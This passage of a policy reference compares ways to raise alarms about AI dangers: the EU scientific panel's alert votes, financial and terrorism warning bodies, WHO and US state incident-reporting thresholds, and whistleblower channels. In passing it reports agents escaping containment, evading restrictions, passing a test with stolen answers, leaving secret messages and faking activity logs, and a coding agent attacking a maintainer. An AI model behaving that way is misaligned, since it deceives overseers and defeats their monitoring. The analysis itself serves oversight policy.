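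The AI Office is not obliged to go that far. The recital refers to alerts that "trigger" follow-ups, but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Refusing a request for information requires reasons, and the AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on such requests and its decisions. The regulation contains no similar duty for closing an alert. Thirty-one experts could therefore agree that a model was dangerous and learn two weeks later, without explanation, that the AI Office had closed the matter. The rules would allow this, though it would be unwise because the experts would probably object.

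### Minorities, secrecy and the missing rulebook

A minority of the panel cannot issue an alert, however well-informed it is. If the panel splits 30 to 30, there is no alert. The regulation also does not provide for a dissenting opinion that would tell the AI Office that half the panel was alarmed. This matters most for dangers that only a few members understand. An alert about an AI-designed virus, for example, might depend on whether a handful of biosecurity specialists can convince two dozen colleagues who work on other subjects.

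Confidentiality makes the panel members' job harder. If the AI Office obtains records from a developer, only the rapporteur and the two other members working on the task may see them, so up to 57 of the 60 members may have to vote based on a summary. The panel still brings more people to the question than a single official would, but its members can pool their expertise least when the evidence comes from inside a company.

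Members who lose the vote, or expect to, have other options. Three of them can ask the chair for a hearing, whose public conclusions could draw attention to their concern. Twenty can authorise a request for information, which might persuade some of the doubters.

The regulation is also unclear about whether an alert becomes public. It requires the Commission to publish the members' names and declarations of interest, the panel's rules of procedure, its opinions and recommendations, and the conclusions of hearings. Alerts are not on that list. An alert arguably counts as an opinion, because alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's listed tasks, but even then the Commission could withhold it to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. Members must also keep confidential information secret, so they might not be able to explain an alert publicly.

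If alerts remain secret, the third argument for a panel is much weaker, because a warning from 31 experts is much easier to dismiss when only the AI Office has read it.

The panel's rules of procedure could settle some of these questions. The regulation requires the rules to cover voting and to be public, and it lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but not to any rules of procedure, and the Commission does not appear to have published them elsewhere. So outsiders don't know whether the panel has agreed on its rules, or whether it has a quick way to vote in an emergency.

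### How independent is the panel of the Commission?

The panel is better protected from AI companies than from the Commission. Its members may not work for a developer, but the Commission selects them for two years at a time and decides whether to renew their terms. It also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat and must agree to the rules of procedure. Members receive pay for work on tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid.

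This matters because the Commission has other interests to weigh and may not always welcome an alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on a renewed EU push for a global AI pact, which President Trump has so far declined to support. An alert about an American model could arrive at a delicate moment in those talks. There is no evidence that the Commission has discouraged an alert, but the panel needs the AI Office's cooperation to obtain records, and the AI Office decides whether to act on an alert. A vote therefore protects the experts' conclusion from pressure more than it protects their access to records or the response to their alert.

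### Sixty members from 37 countries

The EU also tried to prevent any one country from dominating the panel. Each EU member state, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members. Together these countries must provide at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members.

Kai Zenner, who works for a German member of the European Parliament, objected to these quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he asked whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI. In his account, national governments had insisted on the quotas because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He wanted the Commission to choose people, including younger researchers, who had experience testing models independently of the leading companies,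 whatever their nationality.

The Commission could have used an exception already in the regulation, as Zenner urged it to. It does not have to appoint someone from a country if no candidate from there meets the criteria, or if doing so would leave the panel without expertise in a necessary field.

According to the published list, 29 of the 30 countries covered by the quota, including all 27 in the EU, have at least one member. Only Liechtenstein has none. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from other countries, choosing Bengio and one other Canadian, two Americans and two Britons, among others. It may well have turned away stronger candidates from outside Europe, although the list alone can't prove it.

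The quotas restricted where the Commission could look for Europeans less, because they depend on nationality rather than residence. According to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, two of the three Italian members work at Oxford and Cambridge. A small country with no leading AI laboratory can likewise put forward someone who works at one abroad.

The best argument for quotas is that they make it hard for one government to engineer an alert against a foreign competitor, or for a company to claim that one did. Seven countries have three members each, and none has more, so an alert would need support from people of at least 12 nationalities to reach 31 votes. The regulation also cites fair geographical representation and diverse perspectives as reasons for the quotas. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, and they may find that help more useful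 if some members know their country.

This benefit comes from the maximum of three, while Zenner objects mainly to the minimum of one and the four-fifths rule. The EU could keep the maximum and drop the other two. It would then need to persuade governments without a member on the panel to trust its warnings, and they presumably asked for the quotas because they were reluctant to do that.

### The panel's first six months

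The Commission began looking for panel members in June 2025. That August, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its own enforcement powers began. The panel did not exist for most of that year. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026, two months before the powers took effect. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

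The panel faced its first serious test almost immediately, with the July break-in at Hugging Face. It held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The members discussed models that had escaped human control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

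After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether each had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, as reported in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

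Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës then attended meetings of the EU's two other advisory bodies on AI on 16 and 18 November to discuss how the three bodies could work together. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its enforcement work so far and invited members to suggest future topics. In the afternoon the members discussed the scope of their first projects, on model evaluation, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

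The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by then. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none, and there has been no public report of one. But an alert could have gone unpublished, since it is unclear whether the Commission has to publish them.

Calling the absence of an alert a failure would be unfair, because the AI Office was already investigating the summer's incidents and would have learned little from a formal warning. The panel influenced the investigation through informal advice, without having to find 31 votes. As a result, however, the first six months provide almost no evidence about how well a voted alert works. The real test will come when the AI Office has overlooked a danger or would rather not pursue it.

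The panel's early record raises a doubt about its speed. It held a special meeting on the break-in more than two months after OpenAI disclosed it, when the AI Office had already been questioning developers for nearly six weeks. New bodies often start slowly, and the panel's members have other jobs, mostly at universities. But the delay could have been serious if no other body had been investigating.

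### A higher majority for going public

The European Systemic Risk Board is a panel with a different voting rule. It watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole and can issue warnings and recommendations about them. The European Parliament and Council established it through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010).

The Board makes its decisions through its General Board, which has 37 voting members. Most are governors of national central banks. The others include the president and vice-president of the European Central Bank, the heads of three financial regulators, a representative of the Commission and the three leaders of a scientific advisory committee. Voting members may not hold a post in the financial industry or in a national government.

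The General Board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish it. At least two-thirds of the voting members must attend for either vote. If the minimum of 25 attend and vote, 13 can adopt a warning and 17 can publish it. If all 37 attend and vote, the numbers are 19 and 25.

A public warning probably requires a higher majority because warning the public about banks can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. A confidential warning doesn't carry that risk, so the Board can issue one with less agreement. The regulation also provides for a confidential warning to the Council, where the EU's governments meet, if the Board determines that a financial emergency may arise.

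AI alerts pose a similar problem. Publishing the details of how Halden's agents broke into the grid operators could help an attacker do the same, but operators elsewhere can't change their passwords if nobody warns them. Under a rule like the Board's, the scientific panel could warn the AI Office with 31 votes and publish the alert with 40, assuming every member voted. Members who were sure about the danger but worried about publicity could vote for the alert and against publishing it. The drawback is that 21 members could block publication, so a sensible version would at least let the panel warn the people directly at risk without needing 40 votes.

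Two-stage voting improves on the EU's rules for AI alerts because it settles who decides whether to publish an alert. Under the current rules, the panel's experts could vote for an alert without knowing whether anyone outside the AI Office would see it.

A third of the Board's voting members can also demand an extraordinary meeting, a right the regulation on the scientific panel doesn't give its members. Absences matter less on the Board than on the panel, because the Board counts only those present. Absent members can defeat a warning only if attendance falls below the minimum, and even then the chair can call another meeting, at which a third of the members is enough. At least 13 people would have to attend and 7 would have to agree.

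The drawback of that flexibility is that 7 central bankers and officials can hardly claim to speak for all 37. This may matter less for the Board because its members run powerful institutions and can follow up a warning themselves. The scientific panel's members have no such powers, so they depend more on showing that a majority of them agree.

The Board protects its members from pressure partly by keeping their discussions confidential. It can publish an account of a meeting as long as it doesn't identify who said what. Confidentiality helps a central bank governor support a warning that the government at home would dislike. It also prevents the public from holding anyone responsible for a bad decision, which is what people who would rather have a single official decide dislike about panels.

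### The UK's terrorism threat level

In Britain, a group of officials called the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) decides how likely a terrorist attack is, and ministers have no say in it. JTAC has existed since 2003 and works from the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service. According to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, it brings together experts from the police and government departments to analyse intelligence. Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* puts the number of departments and agencies involved at 16.

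JTAC chooses from five levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely, and "severe" that it is highly likely. This scale lets JTAC express concern when the evidence is worrying but incomplete. The EU's scientific panel, like the WHO's Director-General, has no lower level of alert, although the panel can explain in the text of an alert how sure it is.

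In April 2026 the group showed it could act quickly. An attacker stabbed people in Golders Green, north London, on 29 April, and JTAC completed a review and raised the threat level from substantial to severe the next day. The UK government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributes the change both to the stabbing and to a threat from individuals and small groups that had been rising for some time. JTAC had presumably been following that trend for months, so it was already prepared to raise the level when the attack happened.

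The centre also lowers its warnings, as it did in February 2021 when it reduced the level from severe to substantial. Patel (2021), then Home Secretary, told Parliament that the centre keeps the level under constant review and formally reviews it every six months. The panel can withdraw or correct a qualified alert, but nothing requires it to check whether an old one is still accurate.

JTAC is good evidence that a group can pool expertise and still decide within a day, but weaker evidence for voting. The security minister calls the result an "agreed assessment" in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Jarvis 2026, *UK National Threat Level*), and the government's public statements don't mention a vote. JTAC's analysts also work on terrorism full time and already have the intelligence, whereas the EU's experts have to ask for a developer's records and fit the panel around their other work.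 If the panel turns out to be slow, these differences will probably explain more of the delay than the time it takes to count votes.

The evidence that ministers stay out of JTAC's decisions comes mainly from ministers, and JTAC's staff belong to departments and agencies that answer to ministers. But governments of both main parties have told Parliament the same thing. In the UK government's *Security Minister statement on national security and threat level*, the minister repeated that the decision was independent. After these public statements, a minister who pressed JTAC to keep the threat level down before an attack would find it very hard to explain afterwards. The European Commission has made no equally explicit promise about the scientific panel's alerts, but it could make one without changing the law.

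## The case for written thresholds that trigger a report

British ministers leave the threat level to JTAC, but its analysts still have to use their judgment each time they set it. A written threshold leaves much less to decide. Legislators or regulators set a condition in advance, and once it is met, a report is mandatory. The report then doesn't depend on someone at Halden having the courage to call the regulator, or on a panel reaching 31 votes.

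People who favour thresholds point out that whoever should report usually has reasons to wait. Suppose Halden's head of safety learns of the break-in on Monday, with a product launch due on Thursday. If reporting is up to her, she can tell herself that another week of investigation would be more responsible, but she can't wait that long if the law requires a report within 72 hours. She can also tell her colleagues that she had no choice, which is easier than telling them their product is dangerous.

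Legislators can debate a written threshold before anyone knows which company will cross it. Afterwards, outsiders can check whether a company crossed it and when the report arrived. It is much harder to show that an official or a panel exercised poor judgement.

Thresholds suit reports better than alerts because an unnecessary report takes an authority some time to read, while an unnecessary alert could lead grid operators to change every password overnight. A legislature can therefore set the threshold for a report quite low, but the American states that have written such laws for AI have set it high.

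### A list of diseases and four questions

The best-known threshold of this kind is the WHO's decision chart for outbreaks, in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. A government must automatically notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype.

For some other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They do the same for any other event that might concern other countries, even if they don't know its cause:

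1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 clearly met this threshold because it was serious and had already crossed a border.

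The same test would give a clear answer on Halden. The harm isn't serious yet, because the power is still on. But nobody expected the agents to use those passwords, and they have already reached operators in two countries. Those two yeses would require a report, which under the WHO's deadline would be due within 24 hours of the assessment.

The list leaves almost no room for argument, but it covers only diseases that its drafters already knew. The questions can cover a new danger, since being unexpected is itself a ground for reporting. However, a government that fears for its tourist trade can usually find a reason to call an outbreak minor. To limit this, Annex 2 gives examples of what makes an event serious, such as cases among health workers. Because Annex 2 uses both methods, a government must report smallpox but can still dispute whether a strange pneumonia needs reporting.

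### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
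3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

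New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four kinds of incident, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

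| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities |
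| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
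| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same developers, for models with a link to New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

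Suppose Halden's agents had injured a technician, and the engineer had seen this in the logs on Monday. If the danger had passed, New York's deadline would be that Thursday, and California's would be a Tuesday, 15 days after the engineer saw the logs. Halden might argue in California that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation confirmed that the agents were to blame, though New York's wording makes that argument harder there.

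In both states, a report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from public records laws. Members of the public can file reports too, but the state only has to review those from developers. If a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but these penalties don't apply to them.

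In the original Halden example, where nobody is hurt, the company would probably have five days under the EU's Code to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It would probably have no duty to report in California or New York, because the agents used passwords that belonged to the grid operators and there is no sign that the agents deceived Halden. The four questions for disease outbreaks would therefore trigger a report that two laws written for AI probably would not require.

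### The Hugging Face break-in

The real break-in of July 2026 produced the same result. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the facts then known with the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. No one had been physically injured and the financial loss was limited, so only the part of the definition covering deception could still apply.

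To count as deception, the incident had to meet several conditions. OpenAI's agents had evaded its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but it wasn't clear that they had tried to hide this. The incident arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was showing a materially increased catastrophic risk. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

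California's government agreed. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also came too late, because 15 days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had passed by early August.

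Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out in July that a company may be unable to tell whether its model deceived it, or how much the risk has grown, until someone investigates. They argue that a reporting duty should produce that information instead of depending on it. They would require reports of loss of control and model theft even when no harm results, and of surprising events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. Most of these reports could have relaxed deadlines, and in an emergency a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

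California could require a report when a developer's own agents escape a test and attack another company, without requiring reports of ordinary password thefts. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair concern, because an agency that receives a report of every stolen password may overlook the important reports, but it doesn't justify excluding a case in which a developer's agents attacked another company.

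Governor Gavin Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Starting in 2028, New York's office will have to recommend any updates needed to the whole of New York's law.

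OpenAI itself would now accept a lower threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company had previously opposed the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. A threshold worded this way depends on what the agents did, so nobody would have to wait for an injury or prove what the agents were trying to hide.

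### Eight criteria for an international response

The most thorough attempt to test such thresholds is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wanted a rule for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. After comparing AI laws with rules from fields such as health, finance and aviation, they reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

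1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
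5. Harm: has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate. Meeting the third criterion is enough to escalate, as is severe harm that spreads across borders. "Alert", which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this reference, means that countries should share information or offer support. It applies to near misses and to incidents that matter across borders but aren't severe enough to escalate. The assessor discards everything else.

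The third criterion works like the WHO's list of four diseases. Gomez and colleagues think it's right to act before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. For instance, a developer may notice that someone has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it.

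The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents, most of them from a public database, and varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
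| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
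| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

### One incident, step by step

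The Grok case shows how the criteria apply. Thousands of users, acting separately, made these images, some of which showed children. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour. AI was a cause because Grok generated the images, and no exclusion applied. The case did not escalate immediately because Grok had not helped anyone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control, and its weights had not leaked.

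A single image might have scored 2 or 3 for severity, so the assessors would probably never have escalated the case if they had scored each image separately. The pattern criterion let them assess all the images together, and they escalated the case because the combined harm was severe enough.

The last step is not straightforward, because Gomez and colleagues put the combined harm at level 4 or 5 in one place but elsewhere report that the case scored 3 in several categories and did not reach 4 in any. They also say their method cannot add categories together. On a strict reading, harm below level 4 that crosses borders leads only to an alert. The ChatGPT case has the same problem. Escalating both cases seems sensible, but the assessors appear to have relied on their own judgement where the written threshold could not settle the outcome.

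The coding agent case also depended on judgement. The team filed it under loss of control, and losing control of a model is one of the grounds for immediate escalation. But the case led only to an alert, so someone must have decided that this agent, whose operator nobody had identified, did not meet that ground. Another assessor might have disagreed, and Gomez and colleagues accept that this could happen with their method.

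The test is better evidence about missed alarms than about false ones. The team chose ten incidents that had already attracted attention and that covered the main areas of risk. Nobody applied the criteria to a large set of routine software faults to see how many would escalate. The school shooting shows a different limit. The assessors discarded the case because AI did not cause the shooting, which is reasonable if the question is whether countries should coordinate. But if the allegation is true, the company had a warning that could have mattered to the local police.

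### Why written thresholds miss some incidents

Gomez and colleagues found four recurring weaknesses in existing rules. One is that most require harm to have happened already, even for dangers that leave little time to act. They misread SB 53 on this point when they write that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports mentions only death and bodily injury, as the published text and an analysis by the California State Assembly both show. Property damage appears in a separate part of the law that protects whistleblowers.

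The mistake understates their case, because a thief could steal a model and cause $100 million in damage without triggering this part of California's reporting duty if nobody was hurt.

They also describe 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as SB 53's thresholds, but those figures only define a catastrophic risk. One injury is enough to trigger a report if it results from a stolen model or a loss of control. Their example of what the law would miss is a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That attack would probably still go unreported, since it involves no bodily injury and falls below both figures.

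Existing AI rules also tend to treat incidents one at a time. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "single incident" and has no rule for combining related ones. The EU's digital resilience rules already require financial firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

Other thresholds are too vague for anyone to apply under pressure. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. A developer would have to work out which obligations are relevant, then what a breach of each would look like in its data. The financial rules are a more practical model, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two or more member states.

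The hardest harms to catch have no clear beginning or end. If hundreds of thousands of people a week show signs of mental distress while using a chatbot, no incident happens on a particular day. If a rule counts this as an incident, it will always be triggered and people will soon ignore it, but leaving it out means missing the problem entirely.

### Watching for a change in the rate

For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud. A bank knows roughly how much it normally loses, sets a tolerance, and escalates when losses exceed it, instead of raising the alarm over every stolen card.

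OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show the risk factors in the table above. Suppose a regulator required a report whenever this share passed 0.09% or rose three months in a row (both limits are invented). A jump to 0.1% would trigger a report, and so would a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in three monthly steps.

Setting written thresholds would take three steps. First, companies and regulators would have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures what it calls "disempowerment potential", which overlaps only partly. Next, companies would have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do now. Only then could anyone set sensible tolerances, probably with data from several developers.

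The proposal fills a gap, but it has two problems. First, a tolerance treats the starting level as acceptable, and 500,000 people a week is a lot. Gomez and colleagues want the tolerances to come from shared standards, because otherwise each company will in effect choose its own. Second, a company's figures will rise if it gets better at spotting distress, even if its users are no worse off. A regulator could reduce such false alarms by requiring the company to run its old and new detection methods side by side for a while.

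Developers would still fail to report some harms, however low the threshold, because they have no sign of them. Gomez and Machado (2026) note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered these campaigns.

### Graded levels in China

Most of these thresholds determine only whether a report is due. China is building a more graduated system. Its general emergency law already grades early warnings for disasters in four colours, from blue for the least serious to red for the most. For AI, a national standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines also set out measures for each phase of an emergency, such as automated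 monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Severity levels grade an incident that has already begun. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed thresholds that apply before an incident begins. Under their voluntary framework of July 2025, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and extra oversight. If it crosses a "red line", its developer may have to restrict further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread.

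Zhang and colleagues want China to make something like this compulsory. Regulators would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safety measures for each threshold. Such a system avoids SB 53's main flaw, because a model can cross a threshold before it hurts anyone. It also gives people a step they can take when they are only 40% sure, an option the WHO's Director-General lacks.

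A capability threshold works only if someone runs the tests and interprets the results honestly, and even then the results may be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A less cautious company could have looked at the same results and decided that the model was still some way short of the threshold. Outsiders often can't check the results themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

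Companies can also rewrite thresholds they set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A policy director at METR worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without a clear point at which to stop. Legal thresholds are harder to abandon, which is the best reason to adopt Zhang and colleagues' suggestion of putting thresholds into law.

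### Dangers that nobody listed

One objection to written thresholds is that people can only list dangers they have thought of. The 2005 health regulations listed SARS two years after it spread around the world, and they could not have listed COVID-19.

The Hugging Face case supports this objection less than it appears to. California's legislators had anticipated that models might evade control or carry out cyberattacks on their own, and they included both in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the break-in because they required death or injury, damage on a huge scale, or deception that met several further conditions. A legislature can correct that by removing conditions, without predicting anything new.

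For new dangers, an AI law could borrow the WHO's question about whether an event is unusual or unexpected. Halden would then have to report anything that surprised its own engineers and could affect people outside the company. But Halden would decide what counts as surprising, and it has reasons to set a high bar. Thresholds are supposed to avoid this reliance on the notifier's judgement.

The WHO can ask a government to verify a report that came from someone else, which partly solves this problem. California and New York already accept reports from the public, so either could add a similar verification step. Under such a rule, if a grid operator told the state that Halden's agents had got into its systems, the state would have to ask Halden about it, and Halden would have a day to respond.

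## The case for letting anyone with evidence raise the alarm

The grid operator in that example holds no office and has no vote, but it has noticed Halden's agents in its control system. Supporters of letting anyone with evidence raise the alarm think many warnings start this way. A danger first shows up in a log file, a customer's account or a researcher's test, and the person who sees it is often junior or works for someone else. If she needs a manager's permission to warn anybody, the manager can refuse, and no official or panel will learn that there is anything to decide.

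Supporters demand that anyone with evidence be able to pass it to an authority that has to read it. If the authority does nothing, or if there is no time to ask, they should also be able to go public without losing their job. An official or a panel can still decide whether to issue an alert, because neither demand gives that power to the person with the evidence. This view is therefore compatible with most of the others. It conflicts only with arrangements that let a company or government control which evidence reaches the people who decide.

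### The doctors in Wuhan

WHO already accepts evidence from anyone. Before the 2005 rewrite, its health regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and gave WHO no formal basis for using reports from other sources. Article 9 of the current regulations lets WHO act on reports from doctors, newspapers or online forums, once it has assessed them and tried to verify them with the government concerned. WHO normally tells governments where a report came from, but can protect the source if it has good reason to. It has long said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

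COVID-19 tested this arrangement. On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. She circled the words and sent a picture to a former classmate. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who told old classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to a local market had SARS. The hospital reprimanded Ai. On 3 January the police made Li sign a statement that he had spread false information and disturbed public order. He went back to work, caught the virus and died in early February. A central government inquiry later found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand of Li.

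Li mistook the virus for the one that causes SARS, when it was a close relative. A rule protecting honest and reasonable warnings would have covered him, but one requiring accuracy would not. Early warnings usually contain mistakes of this kind because the people who give them have little evidence, such as a single laboratory report.

WHO heard about the outbreak despite the reprimands. On 31 December it found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and a post on ProMED, an outbreak news service that had picked up the rumours on Chinese social media. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and got an answer two days later, past the 24-hour limit for a first reply.

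The harm probably came afterwards, because doctors who had watched the police punish a colleague had good reason to keep quiet. Hospital staff were among those who could see the virus spreading between people, which Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January. Nobody can say how many days were lost as a result. But Article 9 gave WHO the right to use the doctors' evidence without giving the doctors any protection, and people will withhold a lot of evidence if they are afraid to report it.

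### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

American aviation solved much of this problem in the 1970s by keeping the reports away from the regulator. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew nearly flew into high ground while approaching Washington. United warned its own pilots but no one else. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit the same high ground, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. It soon concluded that it was the wrong body to receive the reports, because it could suspend the licence of a pilot who confessed a mistake. So it asked NASA, the US space agency, which has no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976.

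Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may phone the sender to clear up a detail. They then remove everything that could identify the sender or anyone else in the report, return the part of the form with the sender's name, time-stamped as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, such as a faulty beacon or a confusing procedure, they send an alert message to whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act on it.

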